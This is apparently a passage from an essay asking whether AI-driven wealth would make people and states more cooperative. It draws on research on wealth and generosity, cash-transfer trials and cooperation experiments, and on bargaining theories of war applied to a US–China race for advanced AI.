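Many people also believe that wealth makes people selfish. This view owes much to the psychologist Paul Piff. He and his colleagues reported in 2012 that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers at a crossroads and to ignore a pedestrian waiting to cross. In one of their laboratory studies, people prompted to think of themselves as high in status took more sweets from a jar meant for children. In 2010, Piff and others reported that lower-class participants gave away more in an experimental game.

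Larger studies have mostly found the opposite. In 2015, Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle analysed surveys of thousands of people in Germany, the United States and other countries. People of higher social class were more likely to volunteer and give to charity, and gave a higher percentage of their income. They were also more trusting and trustworthy in an economic game with a stranger. Two later replications of one of the 2010 studies, with methods registered in advance, did not find that poorer people gave more.

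In a field experiment, the economists James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop deliberately delivered letters to the wrong homes in a Dutch city, some with cash visible inside, and recorded which households passed them on. Rich households returned substantially more of the letters than poor ones. In an early version of the paper, the difference disappeared once the economists allowed for the financial pressure on poor households and for how much more the cash was worth to them. They concluded that the rich were neither kinder nor more selfish than the poor and just had more money.

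This makes Piff's conclusion unlikely as a general rule. The surveys don't prove that wealth improves people either, since those who earn more may have been more reliable to begin with. But the Dutch experiment suggests one way abundance could help. A person who is short of cash may keep money that isn't hers even though she knows she shouldn't, and that temptation would weaken if nobody were short of cash.

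Some of the apparent selfishness of the rich may come from seeing poorer people. Sands (2017) had petitioners ask affluent passers-by to support higher taxes on millionaires, and placed a poor-looking person nearby at random times. Over 2,591 requests, people were less willing to sign when that person was there. The passers-by were equally rich in both conditions, so wealth alone can't explain the difference. If this pattern is general, tenfold growth that left the gap between rich and poor visible would not make the rich more willing to share.

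### Children in Cherokee families

The best evidence that money can make people more cooperative comes from a study of children. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, opened a casino in 1997 and shares part of the profits equally among its members. In the early years, each adult received about $4,000 a year. Researchers had been following some 1,400 children in the area since 1993, about a quarter of them Native American. Randall Akee and his colleagues could therefore compare children whose families received the money with children whose families didn't, before and after the payments began.

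They found that the payments made children more agreeable and conscientious, and reduced their emotional and behavioural problems. The children who started with the most problems improved most. Agreeableness is the trait that personality psychologists most associate with being considerate and easy to work with, and conscientious people tend to keep their promises. Akee and others had also found that the payments reduced minor crime among teenagers.

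*Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* examines voting in the same families. Children from the poorer households became more likely to vote as adults, while their parents voted no more than before. That fits the socialization hypothesis and may explain why OpenResearch's payments to adults had so little effect.

But the payments weren't random, since they depended on belonging to the tribe. The casino also brought jobs, and Cesarini and colleagues suggest that parents' better prospects could explain some of the fall in teenage crime. When they combined that result with their own estimates and those from a Danish study of refugees, they found that a 10 percent rise in parents' income was associated with only about 0.4 percent less crime among children.

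OpenResearch's trial didn't reproduce the Cherokee results for children either. *New Research*, the economist Sarah Miller's online summary of the trial's papers, reports that parents who got $1,000 a month spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. But most school outcomes didn't change, and parents reported more stress and developmental difficulties in their children, possibly because they were watching more carefully.

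The Cherokee payments may have worked better because they had no end date. A family can plan a child's upbringing around money it expects to continue, but three years of payments cover only a small part of a childhood. Landry (2024), in a report for the Jain Family Institute, says that American pilots have been too short to test whether payments to families with children bring long-run economic benefits. The result may also be peculiar to one community. About 350 Native American children took part, while the lottery studies included millions of children and found no sign that parents' winnings kept children out of trouble.

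### Everyone at once, for life and without work

Under AI-driven abundance, most people would grow rich at the same time. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, with more than 40,000 recipients, or roughly one American in 8,000. When so few people receive money, rents don't rise, employers don't change what they pay, and nobody has to adjust to neighbours who are suddenly as rich as they are.

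Judging from experiments that give money to individuals, we could underestimate or overestimate how much more cooperative people would become if everyone were richer. A whole town with money might develop habits of giving that a single recipient would not, and its politicians might find less support for blaming outsiders. But a lottery winner gains rank as well as comfort, and everyone can't rise in rank at once. If gaining both doesn't make people more law-abiding, comfort alone seems unlikely to. The charity GiveDirectly comes closer to enriching everyone together by paying every adult in some Kenyan villages for twelve years, but the payments are only about 75 cents a day.

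Security for life is also hard to test. People in OpenResearch's trial knew from the start that the money would stop after three years. It reduced their stress considerably in the first year, but this improvement had disappeared by the second. They may have got used to the money, as people do in Friedman's account, or they may have started worrying about its end. A permanent income would avoid only the second problem. The Swedish lotteries are more informative. One scratch card paid winners between about $1,500 and $7,400 a month for 10 to 50 years, and its 694 adult winners accounted for about a quarter of the prize variation that Cesarini and colleagues used to estimate the effect on crime. Some of these winners had an income for most of their remaining lives, but they won as adults, so they can't show what lifelong security does.

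Nearly all these people could still work, which is the biggest difference from an AI economy. In the 30 randomised pilots with published results on employment, Corinth and Mayhew find that the payments raised the share of recipients with a job by 0.8 percentage points on average. In OpenResearch's trial, some people chose to work fewer hours or take longer to look for a job. Many participants told interviewers that they wanted to support themselves through their own work and didn't want a handout. People might feel very differently about a payment that permanently replaced their wages than about one that added to them.

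The Finnish recipients come closest to that situation, because they had all lost their jobs or never had one. An unconditional payment made them more trusting and more likely to vote, which is encouraging. But they lived in a country where most adults worked, and their skills could still earn them a living if an employer hired them.

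## Cooperation experiments in the United States and China as incomes rose

To see whether people cooperate more when their whole society gets richer, rather than just one person in it, we can compare experiments run decades apart. Psychologists and economists have been putting strangers into social dilemmas since the 1950s, and in that time first the United States and then China grew much richer. Cooperation in these experiments seems to have risen a little in both countries, but it is much less clear that wealth was the reason.

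### How the games work

Most of the experiments used either the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game. In a public goods game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the members, regardless of how much each put in.

Suppose four people get $10 each and can put any of it into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally among them. Each leaves with $20 if they all put in everything, and with $10 if nobody puts in anything. But each dollar returns only 50 cents to the person who put it in, so someone who keeps her $10 while the other three put in all of theirs leaves with $25, which is her $10 plus a quarter of the $60 pot.

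The cooperation rate in such a game is the average contribution divided by the amount players started with. If players give $4 out of $10 on average, the rate is 40 percent. In games where players can only cooperate or not, as in most prisoner's dilemmas, the rate is the percentage of choices that are cooperative.

Researchers also need to know how strong the temptation was in each experiment. They often use an index called K:

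K = (R − P) / (T − S).

R is what each player gets if everyone cooperates, and P is what each gets if nobody does. T is the payoff from defecting while everyone else cooperates, and S is the payoff from cooperating while everyone else defects. In the example, K is (20 − 10) / (25 − 5), or 0.5. People tend to cooperate more when K is higher. The imaginary race between two AI labs also has a K of 0.5, and K stays the same if AI makes every payoff ten times as large.

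### American experiments from 1956 to 2017

*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) pooled 511 American studies with 63,342 participants to test the common belief that Americans had become less willing to cooperate with strangers. It found that cooperation had risen slightly. After adjusting for differences between the games used in the studies, the cooperation rate rose from 38 percent in 1956 to 46 percent in 2017, according to Discover Magazine's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*.

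Cooperation rose by only eight percentage points in 61 years. According to the supplement to *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, the year of an experiment explains only about 2 percent of the variation in results. The rules of the game mattered far more. Letting players talk to each other was associated with a difference in cooperation as large as the trend would produce in about a century, and letting them reward or punish each other with a difference as large as it would produce in nearly eighty years. The timing of the rise is also uncertain. In one analysis, cooperation rose between 1968 and 1999 and then stopped rising, although American output per person kept growing. In a more flexible analysis, no single period showed a clear change.

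Yuan and colleagues found more cooperation when the country had been richer and more urban five or ten years earlier, but also when incomes had been more unequal and more people had lived alone. All four rose over the decades. The correlation with the calendar year is 0.98 for output per person and 0.95 for the share of people living alone. Any two things that rise steadily over the same period will correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

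One way round this is to remove the long-term trend from each series and check whether Americans' cooperation was above trend in years when their incomes were above trend. The correlation was only 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match, and chance could easily explain it. None of the nine other social trends that the researchers tested this way, including inequality and living alone, matched cooperation any better.

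This test is too weak to rule out an effect of wealth. The researchers had to reduce 660 results to one average per year, so a year with a single small study counted as much as a year with dozens. If wealth affects people through their childhoods, as Inglehart thought, its effect would also hardly show up in year-to-year changes. So the American experiments are compatible with wealth making people slightly more cooperative, but they provide very little evidence that it did.

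The samples may also not represent Americans in general, because 626 of the 660 consisted of college students. Other adults cooperated at about the same rate, but they made up only 34 samples. College also became much more common between 1956 and 2017, so later students came from a broader part of society. If this changed how students played, the trend could reflect a change in who went to college rather than in how Americans behaved.

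The stakes were usually small. People who played for real money cooperated about as much as people who played for imaginary money, so a few dollars may make little difference, but we can't infer how the same people would behave if defecting could make them rich. In OrthoAtlanta's *Americans Are Getting Better at Cooperating With Strangers* (2022), the psychologist Melissa Hunt doubts that the finding has any bearing on civic engagement, partisanship or tribalism. Someone can share a pot of money with an anonymous student and still refuse to compromise with the other party.

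### China's faster rise

*The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to 254 studies from 1999 to 2019, with 29,249 participants. An earlier version, *Changes in Cooperation Among Strangers in Chinese Society* (2023), reports that the cooperation rate, adjusted for differences between the games, rose from 33 percent in 1999 to 45 percent in 2019. Without the adjustment, it rose from 44 to 53 percent. On the adjusted figures, cooperation rose by about 6 percentage points a decade in China, compared with 1.3 in the United States.

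China's economy also grew much faster, as we would expect if growth were the cause. But so many other things changed in China at the same time that it is hard to single out income. The table shows how strongly several of them, measured ten years before each experiment, predicted cooperation. The coefficients are standardised, so we can compare them directly.

| Condition in China ten years earlier | Link with cooperation |
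|---|---|
| Output per person | 0.16 |
| Share of people living in cities | 0.16 |
| University students per 100,000 people | 0.17 |
| Divorce rate | 0.18 |
| Share of households with one person | 0.20 |
| Share of people living away from their registered home | 0.25 |

This is weak evidence that divorce makes people in China more cooperative, and the evidence that income does is no stronger. The researchers reported removing the trends from the US data but not from the Chinese data. The number of students per person in China rose about fifteenfold between 1989 and 2019, so changes in the student samples are also a greater concern than in the United States.

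A narrower comparison casts some doubt on the rise. *The belief in a decline in cooperation in the USA and China* (Liu, Spadaro and colleagues, 2026) looked only at prisoner's dilemmas that strangers played once, choosing either to cooperate or to defect. In China, 44 percent of choices were cooperative in 20 studies from around 2010, and 41 percent were in 10 studies from around 2020. Because there are few studies and the two periods overlap, these figures don't show that cooperation fell, but they don't show the rise that the larger analysis found either. American rates in the same kind of game were also nearly flat, at 51 percent around 1960 and 53 percent around 2020.

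### What people expect of strangers

Liu and colleagues collected these rates to compare them with what people believe. They asked 628 Americans and 449 Chinese to guess how many people would have cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma in different years, and offered a reward for accuracy.

| Year | Americans' average guess | Actual rate in American experiments | Chinese participants' average guess about China |
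|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 53% | 51% | 60% |
| 1980 | 49% | 57% | 57% |
| 2000 | 45% | 52% | 44% |
| 2020 | 40% | 53% | 36% |

These are recent guesses about the past, not records of what anyone expected in 1960. There is also reason to distrust them as history, because people guessed that the decline began around the time they were born and saw none before that. Someone born in 1950 and someone born in 1990 therefore date its start forty years apart, and they can't both be right. *The illusion of moral decline* describes a similar error, in which people believe that morality is getting worse although historical records suggest that murder, slavery and conquest have become much less common.

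Surveys taken between 1976 and 2017 show a clear fall in Americans' trust, while cooperation in laboratory experiments held steady or rose.

Expectations matter because many people cooperate only if they think others will. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 30 always cooperate, 20 never do, and 50 cooperate if they expect at least half of the others to. If those 50 expect a cooperation rate of 53 percent, 80 people cooperate. If they expect 40 percent, only 30 do, which gives them evidence that their pessimism was right even though nobody has become poorer or more selfish.

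Such a fall may be hard to reverse. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) had people play a social dilemma repeatedly. A significant fraction of those who were initially willing to match others' cooperation ended up defecting whatever the others did, while hardly anyone changed in the opposite direction.

The best evidence on expectations comes from *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), which describes an experiment in 125 countries. In the American version, two strangers could each choose $100 or $70. If both chose $70, the researchers would give $400 to a charity that fights global warming. If only one chose $70, that person gave up $30 and the charity received nothing.

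*Homo cooperans* (2026), a paper on the full sample of 101,123 people, reports that about two thirds cooperated. According to Daily Sabah's *We are more cooperative species than we think*, participants expected only 47 percent of others to cooperate and were too pessimistic in 124 of the 125 countries. When the researchers gave people information correcting this mistake, more of them cooperated. Unlike the comparisons over time, this result shows cause and effect, and cooperation increased without people first becoming richer.

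It is puzzling, then, that American cooperation didn't fall along with trust. The researchers who studied China, where trust has also declined, suggest that people can be wary of strangers in general and still rely on a particular stranger when both stand to gain. That is plausible, but the pooled experiments can't test it. If it is wrong, people who become richer but more suspicious of each other during the transition might cooperate less than they do today.

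### Rich countries and poor countries

Andre and colleagues also found that cooperation in their experiment varied by country, from 28 percent in Egypt to over 90 percent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. It was generally higher in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.62 between cooperation and the logarithm of output per person. Countries where more people cooperated also had higher rates of blood donation and vaccination, so cooperation in the game seems related to behaviour outside it.

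Much of the link between cooperation and wealth disappears when researchers compare similar places. In the whole sample, a country with 12 points more cooperation than another was on average 93 percent richer. Adjusting for continent, climate, geography and genetic diversity reduced the difference to 21 percent. Between regions of the same country, a one-standard-deviation difference in cooperation was associated with only about 8 percent more output. Some of that last drop is probably due to imprecise measurement, because some regions had as few as ten respondents.

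The researchers mostly think that cooperation helps make countries rich, rather than the other way around, because large firms, trade and research all depend on people who can work with strangers. If that is the whole explanation, a country that grew rich through AI would not become more cooperative as a result.

Wealth might still have played some part. The researchers adjusted the sums to buy about the same amount everywhere, so giving up $30 was a much bigger sacrifice for someone in a poor country. Cooperation may be higher in rich countries partly because people there hardly miss the money. If so, abundance would make small sacrifices easier for everyone. But the stakes were very low, since a participant's choice had roughly a 1 in 1,140 chance of being carried out.

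*Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, by Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, pooled more than 1,500 existing studies and, as Andre and colleagues report, detected no significant differences between societies. Andre and colleagues attribute this to the pooling, because the original experiments differed in group size, payment and rules, which are hard to adjust for afterwards. They are probably right, because two other projects that used the same game in every country also found differences. But the same criticism applies to the American and Chinese trends, which also come from pooling dissimilar experiments. If the method misses a gap as large as the one between Egypt and Sweden, we shouldn't put much weight on a change of eight points over six decades.

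In the United States, cooperation rose as incomes became more unequal, but across countries it is higher where incomes are more equal. At least one of these patterns must be misleading about the effect of inequality, and the patterns for wealth could be misleading too.

### Markets, courts and dealings with strangers

Some of the most useful comparisons come from societies that were all poor. In the late 1990s, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues took economic games to small groups of foragers, herders and farmers around the world. Andre and colleagues report that in public goods experiments in seven of these societies, cooperation was higher where people bought and sold more in markets and where their livelihoods depended more on working together.

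Henrich's team also used the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need large crews, offered more than half on average. Machiguenga farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, whose families do most things for themselves, offered about a quarter. Differences in wealth between individuals did not explain how they played. People can clearly learn to cooperate without being rich, but with so few societies, we can't be sure that markets or joint hunting taught people to share. Groups that already shared well may have found it easier to trade and hunt together.

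VU Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years* explains the American study's results in a similar way, pointing out that people in an industrial society constantly depend on strangers to get what they want. Paul van Lange, who co-wrote the study, thinks they gradually learn to treat strangers as they already treated friends. On this view, Americans became more cooperative because of how they earned and spent their money, and the money itself was a by-product.

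Courts and honest officials also seem to matter. Andre and colleagues found more cooperation in countries with a stronger rule of law and less corruption. They also cite an experiment by Herrmann and others in 15 countries, in which students more often punished the people who had contributed most where the rule of law was weak. Punishment can support cooperation only if people aim it at those who don't cooperate.

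AI could remove many of people's dealings with one another while leaving a country's wealth and courts intact. Today, someone buying a used boat has to decide whether to believe the seller, who has to decide whether to mention a leak. If the buyer's AI agent inspected the boat and bargained with the seller's agent, both people might get a better deal, but neither would have to trust a stranger or be honest with one. The same would happen at work if machines replaced the colleagues, suppliers and customers people now rely on.

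If van Lange is right, people would then get less practice in cooperating, however rich they were. The loss might be slow. Andre and colleagues found that migrants living in the same country differed more in how much they cooperated when their ancestral origins were further apart. If families pass such habits on, cooperation could last for generations after the conditions that produced it had gone. People without jobs would also still have some contact with strangers. In China, domestic travel predicted cooperation about as well as income did. People who no longer had to work could travel more, study longer or join more clubs, although talking to a stranger on a train involves much less trust than a business deal.

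People would also deal with AI agents, and they may treat them differently from other people. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares about 200 Americans with about 200 people in Japan, each of whom played a prisoner's dilemma with either a human or an AI partner. Among the Americans, 49 percent cooperated with a human but only 36 percent with an AI, although they expected both to cooperate about equally often. This suggests that they cooperated less with the AI because they were more willing to take advantage of it, not because they distrusted it. In Japan, people cooperated with humans and AI at almost the same rate.

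## Rich states towards each other: war, arms and aid

MacAskill and Moorhouse think richer societies go to war less, and relations among today's rich countries seem to support this. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, and a fourth is now almost unthinkable. But states, unlike citizens, have no court above them that can enforce a bargain, so they can end up fighting even when both sides would prefer a deal.

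### The capitalist peace

In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) argued that economic development, free markets and similar interests make states less likely to fight each other. One of his reasons is that conquest stops being profitable. An army can seize farmland or a mine, but much of a modern country's wealth lies in its people's skills and in capital that its owners can move abroad.

Another reason is that financial markets let governments in open economies show how determined they are without sending troops. A leader who threatens a neighbour frightens investors, and if he keeps up the threat while money leaves the country, the neighbour learns that he means it.

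Gartzke compared pairs of countries year by year, mostly during the Cold War, and looked for militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full-scale war. Rich neighbours had fewer of them. Wealth did not reduce disputes between distant countries in the same way, because rich states can afford to send forces a long way. Whether distant rich states fight depends more on whether their governments want similar things. Democracies also tend not to fight each other, but this effect disappeared once Gartzke accounted for markets and interests.

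Other researchers think Gartzke dismissed democracy too soon. The political scientist Allan Dafoe reanalysed the data in 2011 and found that Gartzke's result depended partly on which observations he had left out, including those before 1966 and some involving communist countries. With other reasonable choices, democracy still predicted peace. Erich Weede, who also believes in a capitalist peace, thinks free trade promotes peace partly by making countries prosperous and then democratic. If he is right, wealth from AI would bring less peace where it didn't also bring democracy.

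Fear could also explain the result. *Commercial Peace Update*, a 2005 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, quotes a reader who pointed out that Greece and Turkey backed away from war during the Cold War because they feared the United States, not the financial markets. The post calls this the most important line of criticism. Most rich market economies were American allies, so they shared a protector as well as an economic system. Nuclear weapons gave the superpowers another reason to avoid war. But fear of nuclear war can't explain why Sweden and Norway don't fight, and it didn't stop India and Pakistan from fighting in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

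The world as a whole hasn't become peaceful as it has grown richer. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 61 conflicts in 2024 that involved at least one state, the most since the data begin in 1946. Many are civil wars in poor countries, but outside powers often take part. Kempkey and colleagues count six foreign states involved in Sudan's war, and warn that conflicts like this could bring great powers into direct confrontation.

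AI might also make conquest profitable again. Occupying a rich country brings little profit today partly because its engineers and managers can leave or refuse to work. If machines did the work, an invader who captured them intact would need far less help from the population. The defenders could still wipe the software or blow up the power stations, and chip factories would be useless without supplies from abroad. But Gartzke's argument depends on wealth being hard to seize, and AI wealth may not be as hard to seize as wealth that depends on skilled people.

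### Europe in 1914

The best-known objection to the capitalist peace is the First World War, which Europeans fought when they were richer than any earlier generation. German income per person had roughly doubled since 1870, and Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers. Norman Angell's bestseller *The Great Illusion* had already argued that conquest was no longer profitable. He was largely right about the costs, since the war impoverished most of the winners too.

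Defenders of the capitalist peace can reply that Europe was not yet rich enough. By some estimates, Germany's income per person in 1913 was lower than India's is today, and Russia and Serbia were much poorer than Germany. *Commercial Peace Update* reports Gartzke's answer that the mechanisms have only "come to fruition" since then. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a supporter could say after any war that the countries hadn't been rich or integrated enough. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it was far richer than in the 1990s, sold Europe much of its gas, and kept about $300 billion of reserves where Western governments could freeze them.

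Economic growth also helped cause the war in 1914. Russia was industrialising quickly and using French loans to build railways towards its western border. German generals expected it to be much stronger by 1917, and some wanted to fight before then. Higher incomes gave everyone more to lose from war, but they also changed who was likely to win a later one.

### Why two states fight when both would prefer a deal

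Wars destroy things that the two sides could have shared, so in principle there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from finding it.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute an income of 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. B has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. B can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and A can expect 40 − 10 = 30. If they divide the income so that B gets 60 and A gets 40, each is 10 better off than if they fought.

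Fearon finds two main reasons why such a deal may fail. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent. The two estimates add up to well over 100 percent, so no settlement could have satisfied both sides. Japan's spies had given it a much better picture of the two sides' relative strength, but Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it said its army was good, and explaining its war plans would have made them useless.

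The other reason is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when both sides agree about who is stronger. Suppose A is growing, and in a year B's chance of winning will fall from 60 to 20 percent. If B fights now, it can expect 50. If it waits, A can give it at most all of this year's 10. After that, A has no reason to offer more than B could get by fighting then, which is 20 percent of the remaining 90, minus the cost of 10, or 8. B can therefore expect at most 18 by waiting.

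B therefore attacks, even though both would do better by sticking to the 60–40 division for all ten years. A may sincerely promise to do so, but once it is stronger, it can keep 82 of the remaining 90 instead of 36, and nobody can make it honour the promise. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights to avoid the bad peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear that its rival will attack.

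This helps explain why war broke out in 1914. Russia might have promised to leave Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans alone, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. He thinks fear of Russia's growth made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but didn't cause the war by itself, since they hoped at first that Russia would back down.

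A slower change can remove B's reason to fight. If B's chance of winning fell only from 60 to 56 percent in the first year, B could expect slightly more by waiting than by fighting. A can also prevent war by limiting its new strength or handing some of it over. Fearon cites the old European custom of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

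### Why a larger prize doesn't help

The table shows what happens to B's choice if the disputed income becomes a thousand times larger.

| | Income 100, war costs each side 10 | Income 100,000, war costs each side 10 | Income 100,000, war costs each side 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B fights now | 50 | 59,990 | 50,000 |
| B waits | 18 | 27,990 | 18,000 |
| Both keep to a 60–40 division | 60 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

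B fights in all three cases. The larger prize makes the 60–40 division more valuable, but it also increases A's temptation to break the agreement later. In the original example, B would hold back only if war cost it more than 50, half of everything in dispute. With the larger prize, the cost would have to exceed 50,000.

A war might instead destroy a share of the prize. If that is the only loss, B waits only when fighting would destroy more than about 76 percent of the prize, whatever its size. Drexler's argument depended on a similar condition, that fighting would wipe out most of the abundance. A nuclear war could well do that, but a cyberattack that delayed a rival's AI programme would not.

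A larger prize can end a peace that would otherwise hold, if striking first brings an advantage. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning if it attacks first and 45 percent if B does. With 100 at stake and war costs of 10 each, A can expect 50 from attacking first and B can expect 45. A peaceful split of the 100 can give both sides at least that much. If the prize is 1,000 and the costs stay the same, A needs at least 590 to stay peaceful and B needs 540, which together exceed the 1,000 available. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. He thinks first-strike advantages usually make wars more likely by leaving less room for agreement.

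### The race for advanced AI

An AI race between the United States and China could create both of these problems. Oscar Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025) applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Satellites can show how many data centres a rival has built, but not what software runs in them, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead.

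Delaney thinks the commitment problem is worse. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to dominate the world. No other country could then punish it for breaking its earlier promises. If it could guarantee that it would share its wealth, its rivals would much prefer this to risking a nuclear war. But its government would have to make the promise before it had the power and keep it afterwards, just as A would.

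Some leaders already talk as if the loser of the AI race will get nothing. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes this has no reason to expect that losing would leave him even a modest share of a thousandfold increase in wealth, so he won't hold back for the sake of that share. Drexler's argument depends on leaders expecting to share in the wealth whether or not they come first.

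There are also good reasons to doubt that either country would start a war over AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that both have nuclear weapons, and that an attack on data centres or computer networks might not stop the other's programme. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and few would risk nuclear war over something they don't take seriously. But this restraint could disappear if a rival's AI visibly began to improve itself rapidly. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to stop the Soviet Union from gaining an advantage. Taiwan adds to the danger, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

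AI would undermine nuclear deterrence if it let a country find and destroy all its rival's submarines and missile launchers. The weaker side could then no longer protect itself by threatening nuclear retaliation. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that human-level AI will not end nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other, though it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. If he is right, a war would still destroy most of what the two sides were fighting over, and the abundance they expected would give them another reason for restraint. But leaders might still act rashly in a crisis if they feared losing their deterrent.

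Racing to build AI is dangerous even without a war. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that companies and governments are cutting corners on safety and risking catastrophic accidents. In TIME in 2023, Katja Grace compared the race to a crowd on thin ice with abundant riches on the far shore. Everybody can get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints because he expects someone less careful to sprint first. Greater riches give people more reason to be careful, as long as they believe that racing could end in disaster and that latecomers will still get something.

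It isn't clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues say its public statements and behaviour don't suggest that it is, and they think American talk of a race could provoke one. The United States hasn't always behaved like a country in a race for survival either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. This weakens the prediction that the two countries are bound to fight, and means they may still have time to make agreements before either has a decisive lead.

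### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might come to dominate the world without attacking anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) explores how the leader in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output. The United States produces about a quarter today. To reach 99 percent, its economy would have to grow roughly 300-fold relative to the rest of the world's. If it grew by 50 percent a year and the others by 10 percent, this would take about 18 years.

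Normally, poorer countries can catch up by copying the leader's technology. Davidson's scenario relies on *superexponential growth*, in which the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. Suppose one economy has a size of 2 and another a size of 1, and each has an annual growth rate of 10 percent times its size. The larger one starts out growing at 20 percent a year and the smaller at 10 percent. After five years, the larger economy is about 4.6 times the size of the smaller one, up from twice. AI could produce such growth if more output paid for more AI researchers, who then raised output further.

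Forethought, the research group that published the article, describes its conclusions as "lightly held". Trade and spying would help other countries keep up, and the leader would need to secure enough energy and raw materials. A reader argues in a comment on the article that even a small country could pull ahead with a long enough head start, but only if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

Davidson sets aside whether other countries would intervene, but in Fearon's model the outcome depends on it. A country that could outgrow everyone peacefully is in A's position in that model, and its rivals may want to stop it while they still can. Even if they were all getting richer every year, the rivals could still fear the terms they would have to accept later.

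The leader might also extend its advantage into space. In a November 2026 podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord*, guests Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss the possibility that SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity. They consider whether the country could then keep rivals out of space altogether, how those rivals might respond by jamming, hacking or bombing launch sites, and whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to develop the means to break deterrence but not use them, which would leave China relying on American restraint. The two also discuss how space could figure in a grand bargain between the countries, in which American access to space could be traded before the lead became permanent.

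### Uncertainty and defence

Drexler counts uncertainty among the pressures towards cooperation, since a government that can't be confident of winning an AI arms race should prefer an arrangement that keeps it safe if it comes second. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), he expects this uncertainty to last because experts disagree even about what AI can do now, and some research is secret.

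Sarah Kreps draws nearly the opposite conclusion in the volume from Perry World House. She thinks the main danger is the long period in which governments may miscalculate because nobody knows how strong anyone is. She argues that faster progress could make relations more stable by ending that period sooner. Fearon's theory supports both arguments. Doubt about the future weakens B's reason to attack, because B may not decline after all, but doubt about who is stronger today makes it harder to agree on a division. The most dangerous moment might come when the doubt ends and one side sees that it is about to lose for good.

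In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler proposes systems that can defend but not attack, and whose capabilities each side could verify for itself, so rivals wouldn't have to trust each other. In the numerical example, B's share would then no longer shrink as A grew, and A wouldn't need to promise anything. This would solve the commitment problem if such defences are possible and both sides can put them in place before either gains a decisive lead. Drexler sees obstacles, including military and political institutions that are slow to change and governments that may not realise cooperation is feasible. A state about to take the lead would also have to give up an advantage it could have kept.

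Delaney suggests other ways to make promises believable. Reliable lie detection could show whether leaders intended to keep a treaty, though they might change their minds later or lose office. An AI system that refused to help its own country dominate others would be a stronger guarantee, if foreign governments could check it and its owners couldn't retrain it. Countries can also share safety research without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side gained if the other lost control of a missile. Countries likewise don't gain if a rival loses control of its AI, so they have a reason to share safety research even if they aren't generous.

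### What states have spent on arms and aid

Two long-running datasets show what governments have done with higher incomes. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates military spending, and the OECD records aid from its group of donor countries to poorer ones.

| | Around 1960 | Around 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military spending, share of US output | about 9% | about 3% | 3.4% |
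| Aid from all OECD donors, share of their national income | about 0.5% | 0.22% | 0.33% |
| US aid, share of US national income | more than 0.5% | 0.10% | 0.22% |

The United States spent about two and a half times as much on its military in 2024 as in 1960, after inflation. The share of output going to the military fell by more than half over that period, which fits the view that rich countries have less use for war, but the economy grew more than sixfold.

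The share of output that countries spend on their armed forces seems to follow the level of threat more closely than income. It fell after the Cold War, when the main enemy disappeared but incomes rose only gradually. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024, about 2.5 percent of its output. SIPRI calculated that this was 9.4 percent more than in 2023 after inflation, the steepest rise since at least the end of the Cold War. European countries were richer than ever, but Russia had invaded Ukraine. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to aim to spend 5 percent of output by 2035, including 1.5 percent for related purposes such as infrastructure and cyber defence.

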